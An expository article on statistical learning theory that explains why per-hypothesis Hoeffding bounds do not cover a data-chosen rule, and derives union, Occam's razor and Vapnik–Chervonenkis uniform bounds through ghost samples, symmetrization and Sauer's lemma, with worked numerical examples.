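# From Bounds on Each Hypothesis to Simultaneous Bounds on a Whole Class: Union Bounds, Ghost Samples and Data Splitting

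## Why a guarantee for each hypothesis does not cover the one you choose

Statistical learning theory studies how well a prediction rule chosen for its fit to old data will do on new data. Its main results are generalization bounds, which limit, with a stated probability, the gap between a rule's error on a sample and its error on examples from outside the sample. If you write the rule down before collecting any data, a single inequality from 1963 gives such a bound. But a learner sees the data first, compares many rules and keeps one that did well, so the inequality no longer applies to the rule it kept. The standard solution is to prove a bound that holds for all the candidate rules at once, on the same sample. Statisticians call this uniform convergence, and Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis announced the first general theorem of this kind in 1968.

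### The setting

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, introduces the problem with the simple case of predicting whether a student will pass the final exam from their average homework grade. An example is a pair (X, Y), where X is the grade and Y is whether the student passes. A hypothesis h is a rule that predicts Y from X, such as "pass if the average is above 60". The class H is the set of rules the learner chooses from, such as the rules for all possible cutoffs. A loss between 0 and 1 scores each prediction; in classification it is usually 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise.

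The learner receives a sample S of n examples. Two averages matter for each h:

L(h) = the expected loss of h on a new example (true error)

L̂(h,S) = the average loss of h on the n examples in S (sample error)

The learner can compute L̂(h,S) for any h it likes. It never sees L(h), which is the quantity anyone cares about.

The bounds discussed here assume that the examples in S are independent draws from one distribution and that future examples come from that same distribution. They give no guarantee when these assumptions fail. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal and then applied to Twitter. Both are in English, but accuracy can still change dramatically.

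### Hoeffding's inequality and the premise that does the work

The inequality from 1963 is Wassily Hoeffding's. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, notes that Hoeffding's results stood unimproved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted some missing factors. For a hypothesis h that somebody fixes before drawing the sample, the one-sided form is

P( L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

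The same bound holds for errors in the opposite direction, and adding the two gives the two-sided form:

P( |L(h) − L̂(h,S)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the allowed probability of failure, shows that the gap is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1−δ. A sample of n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) examples is therefore enough for a gap of at most ε with the same probability. The one-sided version replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ), and it is enough if the only concern is that the rule looks better on the sample than it really is. Neither version depends on the distribution.

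The proof is short and shows where the premise about h is used. Zᵢ denotes the loss of h on the i-th example.

1. Pick any λ > 0. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level), applied to exp(λ Σ(L(h) − Zᵢ)), bounds the one-sided failure probability by exp(−λnε) times the mean of that exponential.
2. The exponential of a sum is a product of n factors. Because the Zᵢ are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means.
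3. Each Zᵢ lies in [0,1] and has mean L(h). A lemma of Hoeffding's then caps each factor at exp(λ²/8).
4. The total is exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

So the argument needs independent losses, each with mean L(h). Both conditions hold when h does not depend on S. If the learner instead chooses a hypothesis ĥ after looking at S, every Zᵢ depends on all n examples, because all of them helped to determine ĥ, so step 2 fails. Step 3 fails too, because the examples that selected ĥ are no longer typical examples for it. Chan (2020) writes in lecture slides on the same inequality that "Hoeffding is invalid" if h is chosen after seeing the data.

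Seldin gives a more intuitive explanation. Swapping one example in S for a fresh one leaves a fixed h unchanged, so sample and future examples are interchangeable for h, but the swap may turn the learner's ĥ into a different rule. The extreme case is the one-nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the label of the closest example in the sample. The closest example to any point in the sample is that point itself, so the rule's sample error is always zero (provided no two identical inputs have different labels) and gives no information about L(ĥ).

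### Three statements that look alike

Much of the confusion here comes from the order of a few words. Take a class H, a learner that turns each sample S into some ĥ in H, and these three claims:

- Fixed-hypothesis bound: for every h in H, with probability at least 1−δ over S, |L(h) − L̂(h,S)| ≤ ε.
- Simultaneous bound: with probability at least 1−δ over S, for every h in H, |L(h) − L̂(h,S)| ≤ ε.
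- Bound for the chosen hypothesis: with probability at least 1−δ over S, |L(ĥ) − L̂(ĥ,S)| ≤ ε.

Hoeffding proves the fixed-hypothesis bound. A learner wants the bound for its chosen hypothesis.

If the simultaneous bound holds, then outside a set of samples with total probability at most δ, the gap is at most ε for every member of H. The learner's output ĥ is a member of H, so the gap is at most ε for ĥ as well, however the learner chose it.

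The fixed-hypothesis bound holds for every h, but this does not justify replacing h with ĥ, the hypothesis chosen using the sample S. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) gives two reasons. One is that ĥ can be a different rule for each sample, so replacing it with a definite rule requires fixing S first, which leaves nothing random for the probability to be taken over. Applied correctly at that point, Hoeffding's inequality bounds an average of n constants and gives the true but useless result that the sample error is close to itself.

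The other way, which is probably the more helpful, is to think about bad samples. For each h, let B(h) be the set of samples on which the gap for h exceeds ε. The fixed-hypothesis bound limits each B(h) to probability δ. It gives no information about where these sets lie. The learner comes to grief when S falls in B(ĥ), the bad set of the very rule it picked from S, and nothing in Hoeffding's inequality prevents that from happening on every single sample. A simultaneous bound limits the probability of the union of all the sets B(h), and that union contains every sample that could cause trouble. (Nagarajan describes the bad sets as "identical" across hypotheses under a simultaneous bound. That is stronger than necessary: the sets may differ, as long as their union is small.)

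The simultaneous bound implies the bound for the chosen hypothesis, but the converse is false. A learner that ignores the data and always returns the same rule satisfies the bound for the chosen hypothesis, by Hoeffding alone, even if the simultaneous bound is false for H. Requiring the bound for every possible learner, however, amounts to requiring the simultaneous bound, because one such learner always returns the rule with the largest gap, or nearly the largest if H is infinite. The simultaneous bound therefore covers the worst possible choice, which most learners are not designed to make.

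### A thousand coins

Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, a Caltech lecture, calls the fixed-hypothesis case "verification" as opposed to learning, and shows the difference with coins. Toss a fair coin ten times. The chance of ten heads is 1/1024, about 0.1%. Now toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each. The chance that at least one of them shows ten heads is

1 − (1023/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%.

Each coin represents a hypothesis, each toss an example, and heads a correct prediction. Every hypothesis has true error 1/2, and one with ten heads has sample error 0, a gap of 0.5. For any coin named before the tosses, Hoeffding's one-sided bound puts the chance of so large a gap at no more than exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The bound holds, since the actual chance is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But a learner that keeps the coin with the most heads will, more often than not, choose a hypothesis that has no errors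 on the sample and predicts no better than guessing.

In this example, doubling the data offsets a thousandfold increase in the number of candidates. With twenty tosses per coin instead of ten, the chance that any of the 1,000 coins shows all heads drops to about 0.1%, roughly the same as for a single coin tossed ten times. The union bound (the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances) turns this observation into a theorem.

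The coin example is too pessimistic in one respect. The coins are flipped independently, but all the hypotheses in a class are tested on the same sample, so the sample errors of similar hypotheses tend to fall below their true errors together. A thousand grade cutoffs between 60.0 and 60.1 are hardly more likely to produce a misleadingly low error than a single cutoff is. Seldin points out that the richness of the set matters, not the number of rules, which is why a simultaneous bound can still be possible for an infinite class.

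### Birthdays

If the class is rich enough, though, a hypothesis chosen for its low sample error can still have a large true error. In Seldin's example, a learner tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, H contains all 2²ⁿ ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the IDs, and the sample consists of n uniform draws, possibly with repeats. The learner picks an assignment that matches the sample perfectly, so its sample error is zero. But it has seen at most half of the students, and for the rest it can only guess, with a one in two chance of being right. Its expected true error is therefore at least ½ · 0 + ½ · ½ = ¼.

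Seldin calls the argument informal, and the ¼ is an average over guesses, so a learner could in principle get lucky and do better. The argument also underestimates the typical error because it assumes that the n draws hit n different students. When draws can repeat, a large sample leaves about 61% of the students unseen, and the typical true error is nearer 0.30.

Suppose n = 1,000. For any one assignment fixed in advance, such as "every birthday is on an even day", Hoeffding's inequality puts the sample error within 0.043 of the true error with 95% probability. This is true of each of the 2²⁰⁰⁰ assignments in H. But for the assignment that the learner returns, the two errors differ by about 0.30 on practically every sample. So the possibility that Nagarajan raises in the abstract, that the sample is nearly always bad for the chosen rule, occurs in an ordinary setting.

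### Two things people mean by splitting the data

One solution is to restore Hoeffding's premise by splitting the examples into two parts, training the learner on one, and measuring the error of the resulting ĥ on the other. The held-out examples have no influence on ĥ, so it is a fixed hypothesis with respect to them, and Hoeffding's inequality applies directly. In the resulting bound, n counts only the held-out examples, and the size of H does not appear. The drawback is that the held-out examples are not used for training. The bound also holds only as long as nobody uses them to choose between hypotheses.

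Mathematicians also use a data split to prove simultaneous bounds for infinite classes. They imagine a second sample, called a ghost sample, pool it with the first, and study a random division of the pool. This split exists only in the proof, so the learner still trains on all n examples.

In *Transductive, i.i.d., and PAC learning*, a set of course slides, Wang (2026) makes the random split the only source of chance. The labeled pool is fixed, and a uniform draw decides which n of its examples become the training set. If h is chosen before the draw, its training error lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its error on the whole pool with probability at least 1−δ. This is the same as Hoeffding's bound for independent draws, although here the draw is without replacement. The guarantee does not cover the learner's ĥ, which depends on which examples landed in the training set, so Wang too needs a bound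 that holds for all of H at once. The random split helps prove such a bound because a finite pool admits only finitely many patterns of predictions, even if H is infinite.

### A problem to measure the methods on

The methods for getting simultaneous bounds differ a good deal in how many examples they need, and we can compare them on one small problem. Let X be a random number, such as a caller's waiting time. Its cumulative distribution function F(t) is the probability that X ≤ t. The natural estimate F̂(t) is the fraction of the sample at or below t. The CDF problem is to find how many examples suffice for F̂(t) to be within 0.1 of F(t) at every threshold t, with 95% confidence.

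This fits the notation above if we treat each threshold t as a hypothesis whose loss is 1 when X ≤ t and 0 otherwise. The true error of that hypothesis is then F(t) and its sample error is F̂(t), although "error" here doesn't mean a mistake. The class H has one hypothesis for each real number, so it is uncountably infinite.

Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the largest gap over all t between the empirical distribution function F̂ and the true distribution function F shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, Reeve (2024) distinguishes later finite-sample bounds that hold at a specific t, such as Hoeffding's, from the 1956 bound of Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz on the largest gap over all t.

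For one threshold fixed in advance, two-sided Hoeffding with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.1²) = ln(40) / 0.02 ≈ 184.4,

so 185 examples suffice. This is on the safe side. If the threshold happens to be the median of X, the actual chance of a gap above 0.1 with 185 examples is under 1%, not 5%.

If the analyst picks the threshold t after seeing the data, Hoeffding's premise fails because t depends on the sample. The conclusion may still hold, depending on how the analyst picks t. Suppose X has a continuous distribution and the analyst takes t to be the middle observation of the 185. The chance of a gap above 0.1 is still under 1%. Suppose instead that the analyst has a theory of what F should be, compares it with F̂ at every t, and reports the threshold where the two disagree most. If the theory is correct, the reported disagreement is the largest gap between F̂ and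 F, and the calculation that produced 185 does not bound it.

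## Finite and countable classes: the union bound

Suppose a class H contains M hypotheses, all fixed before the sample is drawn. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound for each hypothesis separately, at any failure probability we choose. To make all M bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, we give each a failure probability of δ/M. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is δ.

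1. Fix one h in H. Hoeffding's one-sided inequality, with δ/M in place of δ, gives P( L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≥ √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)) ) ≤ δ/M.
2. The simultaneous bound fails only if S lands in at least one of the M bad sets B(h), where the gap for h is that large.
3. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most M · δ/M = δ.

So with probability at least 1−δ, every h in H satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h,S) + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

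The only difference from the fixed-hypothesis bound is the M inside the logarithm, which becomes 2M in a two-sided version. Step 3 doesn't require the failures to be independent. This matters because the learner scores all M hypotheses on the same examples, so the failures can be dependent.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this kind of result a "what-you-see-is-what-you-get" guarantee and derives a second one from it. Suppose the learner returns the ĥ with the lowest sample error, and let h* be the hypothesis in H with the lowest true error. Nobody knows which one h* is, but it doesn't depend on the sample. Writing ε for the width of the bound,

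L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ,S) + ε ≤ L̂(h*,S) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

The first inequality is the simultaneous bound, the second holds because ĥ has the lowest sample error, and the third is Hoeffding's inequality in the opposite direction for h* alone. The union bound therefore has to cover only M+1 possible failures, so ln((M+1)/δ) is enough and the two-sided bound is unnecessary. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the true error of the learner's choice is at most 0.045 higher than that of the best hypothesis. Sterkenburg cautions that such results describe what will probably happen before the sample is drawn, and that a further argument is needed to conclude from a low error on an observed sample that the true error is probably low.

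### What a longer list costs

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the one-sided width is 0.012 for a single hypothesis, 0.022 for 1,000 and 0.029 for a million. For a width of 0.02, the learner needs 3,745 examples for one hypothesis, 12,380 for 1,000 and 21,015 for a million. Each thousandfold increase in the number of hypotheses adds 8,635 examples.

Solving for M shows that the width stays below ε as long as M is less than δ·exp(2nε²). With 10,000 examples, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the class can contain about 2.6 × 10²⁰ hypotheses.

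That limit is high, but the class of all even-or-odd birthday assignments still exceeds it. Its size, M = 2²ⁿ, grows exponentially with the sample too, and the width doesn't fall below √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83 for any n. Seldin makes this check to confirm that the theorem doesn't contradict the example. The theorem shouldn't give a small width there, since the actual gap is about 0.30.

### Why the price is logarithmic

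The union bound multiplies the failure probability by M, whichever inequality is used for each hypothesis. The allowed gap ε must grow to compensate, and it grows less when the failure probability of a single hypothesis falls faster with ε. Under Hoeffding's inequality, that probability falls like exp(−2nε²), so increasing 2nε² by ln M is enough to offset the factor of M.

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance. A loss between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so the inequality gives

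P( |L(h) − L̂(h,S)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 1/(4nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ/M gives a width of √(M/(4nδ)), which grows with the square root of M. For δ = 0.05 the two inequalities compare as follows.

| Hypotheses | Hoeffding: width at n = 10,000 | Hoeffding: examples for width 0.02 | Chebyshev: width at n = 10,000 | Chebyshev: examples for width 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 3,745 | 0.022 | 12,500 |
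| 1,000 | 0.022 | 12,380 | 0.71 | 12.5 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.029 | 21,015 | 22 | 12.5 billion |

(The Chebyshev columns are two-sided. A one-sided version saves 5% of the examples for a single hypothesis and practically nothing for the longer lists.)

For one hypothesis, Chebyshev's inequality requires a bit more than three times as many examples, which might be tolerable. For a million hypotheses, it permits a gap of 22, although the gap cannot exceed 1. Exponentially small tails therefore make the union bound useful for large classes. When losses are unbounded and we can assume only a finite variance, a different estimator, median-of-means, still gives exponentially small tails.

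### Unequal shares

Nothing in the proof requires the M shares of δ to be equal. Seldin describes δ as a "confidence budget": give hypothesis h the share π(h), where the shares are non-negative and sum to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality with failure probability π(h)δ, followed by the same addition, shows that with probability at least 1−δ, for every h in H,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h,S) + √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

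This is the Occam's razor bound, which Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, credits to Blumer and colleagues (1987) and McAllester (1999). Setting π(h) = 1/M gives the finite-class bound. H can also be countably infinite, because infinitely many positive shares can sum to 1. But the width varies across hypotheses, and a hypothesis with a tiny share gets a wide bound.

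How quickly the shares shrink can matter a lot. For an endless list of hypotheses h₁, h₂, h₃, …, shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … sum to 1 but give hᵢ a penalty of i·ln 2. Shares of 1/(i(i+1)), which Seldin calls "almost as flat as it can get" for an infinite list, also sum to 1 but give a penalty of only about 2 ln i. For the thousandth hypothesis, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the halving shares give a width of 0.19 and the flatter ones 0.029. If the list had stopped at 1,000 and the shares had been equal, the width would have been 0.022, so with the flatter shares, leaving the list open adds fairly little width.

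Seldin's main example is a class of decision trees. A binary tree of depth d asks d yes-or-no questions in turn and ends at one of 2ᵈ leaves, each with a predicted label. There are 2^(2ᵈ) ways to label the leaves. Seldin gives depth d the share 1/2^(d+1) of the budget (a half for depth 0, a quarter for depth 1, and so on) and divides each depth's share equally among its trees, since without prior information there is no reason to favor any one of them. The width for a tree of depth d is then

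√( ((2ᵈ + d + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.024 at depth 3, 0.038 at depth 5 and 0.19 at depth 10. Suppose the learner finds a depth-3 tree with sample error 0.20 and a depth-10 tree with sample error 0.05. The upper bounds on their true errors are 0.224 and 0.240, so a learner who chooses by the bound keeps the shallow tree even though it fits the sample much worse. The learner can compare the two bounds because both hold on the same sample.

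The count 2^(2ᵈ) covers only the labels on the leaves, so it assumes that the question at each internal node is fixed in advance. If the learner instead chooses each question from p candidates, the 2ᵈ − 1 internal nodes add (2ᵈ − 1) ln p to the penalty. With 100 candidates, the width at depth 3 roughly doubles, to 0.047.

### Shares chosen too late

The shares must not depend on the sample. Guan, Farokhi and Zhu (2025), in *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*, describe the order of steps as an exchange between a learner and a verifier. The learner hands over π, the verifier draws the data, the learner picks a hypothesis, and the verifier computes the bound.

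If the learner chooses π after seeing S, the shares still sum to 1, so the addition step still works. But the Hoeffding step fails, because it bounds the probability of a gap above √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) by δ′ for a constant δ′, and π(h)δ now depends on S.

Suppose an analyst tosses each of the thousand fair coins ten times and only then gives the whole budget to the coin with the most heads, so that π = 1 for that coin. At δ = 0.05 the formula gives a width of √(ln(20)/20) ≈ 0.39. The best coin nearly always shows nine or ten heads, a sample error of at most 0.1, so the analyst announces with 95% confidence that its true error is below 0.49. The true error is 0.5, so this claim is false in more than 99.99% of runs. With equal shares set before the tosses, the width would have been 0.70, and the bound would have held but been too loose to be useful.

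The analyst can legitimately keep some choice by writing down K sets of shares in advance, running each with δ/K, and using whichever gives the best result. This adds a ln K term to the penalty.

### Description length as a share

One general way to choose π is to fix a language for describing hypotheses and give each h the share 2^(−length of its description in bits). These shares sum to at most 1 if the language is self-terminating, meaning that no description is the beginning of another. The penalty is then the number of bits times ln 2. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Blumer and colleagues measured simplicity by such codes in the paper that gave the bound its name. A class of 2ᵏ hypotheses needs codes of at most k bits, so a small class counts as simple by this measure even if every hypothesis in it is complicated.

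Recent work also uses description length to get guarantees for large language models. A model with a billion 32-bit parameters belongs to a class with ln M of about 22 billion, which is far too large for any realistic labeled sample. But if the base model existed before the sample, only the changes made by fine-tuning need to be described.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to "judges", models that label another model's responses as safe or unsafe. In one configuration of an eight-billion-parameter judge, fine-tuning sets a single two-bit number in each of 32 layers, 64 bits in all. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for each layer would add 512 bits. Lamb and colleagues use one shared scale instead, which cuts the description from 576 bits to 80. For a sample of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the plain Occam's razor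 bound would be about 0.14 wide with the long description and 0.054 with the short one. They use a tighter inequality from the PAC-Bayes family, which extends the idea to randomized rules. They also use the same examples to train the judge and to certify it. A team that tries K configurations and keeps the best must add log₂ K bits, rounded up, to record which one it kept, or ten bits for 1,000 configurations.

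In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first train a large set of changes to the model without regard to description length, then train a much smaller set to imitate the result. The smaller set is on average 14,796 times more compressible and keeps 84–97% of the performance. The accuracy they can guarantee on new problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries is within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' measured accuracy. The penalty depends only on the description length of the smaller set, because the bound holds for every hypothesis at once, however the final one was found.

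*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes more broadly that the size of a class matters less than the prior weight on the solutions that training finds.

None of this assumes that the truth is simple. Sterkenburg's justification for trading fit against simplicity is a means-ends one: a learner who wants guarantees of this kind has to divide the allowed failure probability among the rules somehow. The theorem would still hold if the learner gave the largest shares to the most complicated rules, but not every rule can get a large share. If the favored rules fit badly, the bound is loose but still valid.

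### Independent rules and copies

When failures are independent and their probabilities have a small sum, the union bound is close to the true chance of at least one failure. Suppose each of 1,000 hypotheses fails independently with probability 0.05/1,000. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4.88%, and the union bound gives 5%. More generally, Kakade states in *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities* that if the probabilities of independent events sum to s, the chance of at least one is no less than s − s²/2. The gap is larger for the thousand coins with ten tosses each, where the union bound gives 98% and the true figure is 62%. With twenty tosses each, the two agree to within 0.1% of their value.

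Langford shows that a learning problem can behave this way. Each example has many yes-or-no features, each an independently corrupted copy of the label, and each hypothesis predicts the label from one feature. If the bound uses exact binomial probabilities, it fails on this problem with probability at least δ − δ², while the theorem allows at most δ. No bound that depends only on n, δ, the shares and the sample errors can be much tighter on every problem.

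In such cases most of the slack comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Take 1,000 independent hypotheses with true error 1/2 and a sample of 10,000. The chance that any of them exceeds the width of 0.022 is about 0.4%, rather than the allowed 5%, and exact binomial probabilities would reduce the width to about 0.019. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) notes that the weighting turns any bound for a fixed hypothesis into one for a countable class, so the exact bound can always replace Hoeffding's. Langford's example is a rule that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 of 100 days. At δ = 0.1 the exact two-sided interval for its true error is 0.30 to 0.47 if it was the only candidate, and 0.26 to 0.51 if it was assigned a tenth of δ. Hoeffding's inequality would give 0.22 to 0.54 in the second case.

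If the class consists of M copies of one rule, all M fail on the same samples, so the chance that at least one fails is δ/M, and the union bound overstates it by a factor of M. With 1,000 copies, the union bound requires 12,380 examples when 3,745 would be enough. Exact copies are easy to remove from the class. Near-copies, such as a thousand grade cutoffs between 60.0 and 60.1, waste almost as many examples and are harder to remove, because doing so requires a proof that two rules that nearly agree on the population also nearly agree on the sample.

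### Why an uncountable class gets nothing

In the CDF problem, each threshold t is a hypothesis, and 185 observations are enough for one threshold chosen in advance. By the two-sided union bound, 300 are enough for ten thresholds, 530 for 1,000 and 876 for a million. The number of observations required by the bound keeps growing as thresholds are added, and no finite set of thresholds contains every real number.

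Unequal shares don't help. The shares sum to at most 1, so at most k thresholds can have a share of 1/k or more. Every positive share is at least 1/k for some positive integer k, so only countably many thresholds have positive shares. All the others have π(t) = 0, and for them the width is infinite.

The union bound holds only for countable collections of events, so it can't show that an uncountable union of events has probability zero, even if each event does. For example, if X has a continuous distribution, the probability that X equals t is zero for every t, yet X is certain to equal some t.

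Still, the 185 observations divide the real line into at most 186 intervals, and F̂ is constant on each, so thresholds in the same interval are indistinguishable on the sample. We can't apply the finite bound to one threshold from each interval, because the sample determines the intervals' endpoints. The 186 thresholds are therefore not fixed in advance, as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

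## Infinite classes: comparing the sample with an imagined second sample

The finite-class bound doesn't cover the CDF problem, because which thresholds we can tell apart depends on the sample. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) solves this by pooling the real sample with a ghost sample and then dividing the pool at random. Once we have the pool, the list of hypotheses we can tell apart is fixed and only the division is still random, so the union bound applies to the list.

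The version below follows Seldin and covers one direction, in which the true error exceeds the sample error.

### Step 1: imagine a ghost sample

Let S′ be n more draws from the same distribution, independent of each other and of S. S′ is called the ghost sample because, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains, nobody has to draw it in practice. Each hypothesis h now has two sample errors, L̂(h,S) and L̂(h,S′).

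The second sample S′ will stand in for L(h), which is hard to work with because it depends on the whole distribution. Two thresholds between the same neighbouring sample points have the same F̂ but usually different values of F, so the gaps L(h) − L̂(h,S) can take infinitely many values on a single sample. The differences L̂(h,S′) − L̂(h,S) depend only on the 2n points in the two samples and take finitely many values.

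### Step 2: replace the true error (symmetrization)

The claim is that

P( some h in H has L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · P( some h in H has L̂(h,S′) − L̂(h,S) ≥ ε/2 ),

provided that exp(−nε²/2) ≤ 1/2.

1. Call S bad if some hypothesis has a gap of at least ε on it. For each bad S, pick one such hypothesis and call it h*. It depends on S, and it may be the worst in the class.
2. S′ is independent of S. As far as S′ is concerned, h* is therefore a hypothesis chosen before the data, and the fixed-hypothesis bound applies. By Hoeffding's inequality, L̂(h*,S′) falls short of L(h*) by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−2n(ε/2)²) = exp(−nε²/2), which is at most 1/2.
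3. Otherwise L̂(h*,S′) is above L(h*) − ε/2. Since L̂(h*,S) is at most L(h*) − ε, the two sample errors of h* differ by at least ε/2.
4. So whenever S is bad, the event on the right occurs with probability at least 1/2 over the draw of S′. Its overall probability is at least half the probability that S is bad.

The reasoning in point 2 is the same as for held-out data, with one sample used to pick the hypothesis and the other to test it. Only one hypothesis is tested, so no union bound is needed yet, and a failure probability of 1/2 is good enough. Vapnik and Chervonenkis can therefore use a crude inequality, Chebyshev's, which guarantees this probability once n ≥ 2/ε².

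If exp(−nε²/2) is larger than 1/2, the final bound below exceeds 1 and is true for that reason.

### Step 3: draw the pool first, then split it

Instead of drawing S and then S′, we can draw all 2n points first and assign a random half of them to S and the rest to S′. Because the points are independent draws from one distribution, both procedures give the same joint distribution for S and S′, so we can analyze the second.

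On a fixed pool, each hypothesis has a list of 2n losses, and two hypotheses that label the pool identically have the same list. There are therefore at most m_H(2n) distinct lists, even if H is uncountable, where m_H(2n) is the largest number of distinct labelings that H can produce on 2n points.

When the pool is split, a single list's average loss over the pool lies midway between its averages over the two halves. The S′ average therefore exceeds the S average by at least ε/2 exactly when the S average is at least ε/4 below the pool average. The n losses in S are drawn without replacement from the 2n in the pool. Hoeffding's inequality also holds for such draws, so the probability of this gap is at most exp(−2n(ε/4)²) = exp(−nε²/8).

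A union bound over the lists multiplies this by m_H(2n). The result holds for every pool, so it also holds on average over pools. Combining it with step 2,

P( some h in H has L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 m_H(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

In the CDF problem with n = 3, the pool has six points. The thresholds label them in seven ways, which are fixed before the pool is split, and there are 20 equally likely splits. For a threshold with three of the six points below it, only one of the 20 splits makes the two halves disagree completely, with all three low points in S′ and none in S.

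*Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* (2026) applies this argument to weighted votes of simple rules. The proof draws a pool of 2n points, splits it without replacement, and considers only the votes that are rarely close to a tie on that pool. This restriction is allowed because it depends on the pool and not on the split.

### Counting labelings

The function m_H(n), called the growth function, is a maximum over all positions of the n points, so it doesn't depend on the distribution. For the thresholds of the CDF problem it is n + 1, since the number of points at or below a threshold can be anything from 0 to n. For any class it is at most 2ⁿ, the number of ways to label n points with two labels.

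A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labeling of them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold has the right-hand point below it and the left-hand point above it, so d = 1. For linear rules on k numerical features, d = k + 1. One shattered set is enough to show that the dimension is at least the size of that set, even if the class doesn't shatter other sets of the same size. For instance, linear rules in the plane shatter three points that form a triangle, but not three points on one line.

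Sauer's lemma limits the growth function of any class with VC dimension d:

m_H(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ nᵈ + 1,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. The proof is by induction. Let B(n,d) be the largest possible number of labelings of n points that shatter no d + 1 of them. Set the last point aside and look at how the labelings treat the first n − 1. Some patterns on those points occur with only one label for the last point, and others occur with both. The total number of labelings is therefore the number of distinct patterns plus the number that occur with both labels.

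- The distinct patterns shatter no d + 1 points, so there are at most B(n−1, d) of them.
- The patterns that occur with both labels can't shatter even d points. If they did, adding the last point, which takes either label with each of these patterns, would give d + 1 shattered points. So there are at most B(n−1, d−1) of them.

So B(n,d) ≤ B(n−1,d) + B(n−1,d−1). The sums of binomial coefficients satisfy the same recursion with equality, by Pascal's rule. The starting values also agree, since B(n,0) = 1 and B(0,d) = 1. The first holds because two different labelings would shatter any point on which they differ.

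The growth function therefore either equals 2ⁿ for every n or is at most nᵈ + 1 for some finite d, so no class has a growth function like 2^√n. Vapnik and Chervonenkis prove this dichotomy with the power d + 1 in place of d. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah each published the sharper bound in 1972.

### What the bound gives

Setting the failure probability to δ and solving for ε gives the VC bound. With probability at least 1−δ, every h in H satisfies

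L(h) ≤ L̂(h,S) + √( 8 ln(2 m_H(2n)/δ) / n ),

and for a class of VC dimension d we can replace m_H(2n) with (2n)ᵈ + 1.

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and d = 10, as with linear rules on nine features, the logarithm is about 102.7 and the width is 0.29. Sauer's sum of binomial coefficients is smaller than (2n)ᵈ + 1, and using it directly reduces the width to 0.26. The class produces at most about 10⁴³ labelings of the 20,000 pooled points, out of roughly 10⁶⁰²⁰ possible ones.

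The bound is wide because the proof halves ε twice, once in step 2 and once when it compares the S half with the pool. The exponent contains ε², so the two halvings shrink it by a factor of 16, from 2nε² to nε²/8. The infinite size of the class is not the cause, since a finite class of 10⁴³ hypotheses would have a width of only 0.071 under the ordinary union bound, a quarter of 0.29.

For the CDF problem we need both directions. The two-sided bound of Vapnik and Chervonenkis is

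P( some h in H has |L(h) − L̂(h,S)| > ε ) ≤ 4 m_H(2n) exp(−nε²/8), for n ≥ 2/ε².

With m_H(2n) = 2n + 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the smallest n that satisfies the condition is 11,544, about 62 times the 185 examples needed for a single fixed threshold. Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one covers every threshold, including one that the analyst picks after seeing the data.

Some textbook proofs use random signs instead of a random split, an idea that leads to Rademacher complexity. Van Erven (2026) uses them in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 5*. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition*, choose them for readability and accept a worse exponent, nε²/32. Their version for distribution functions would require about 51,000 observations in the CDF problem.

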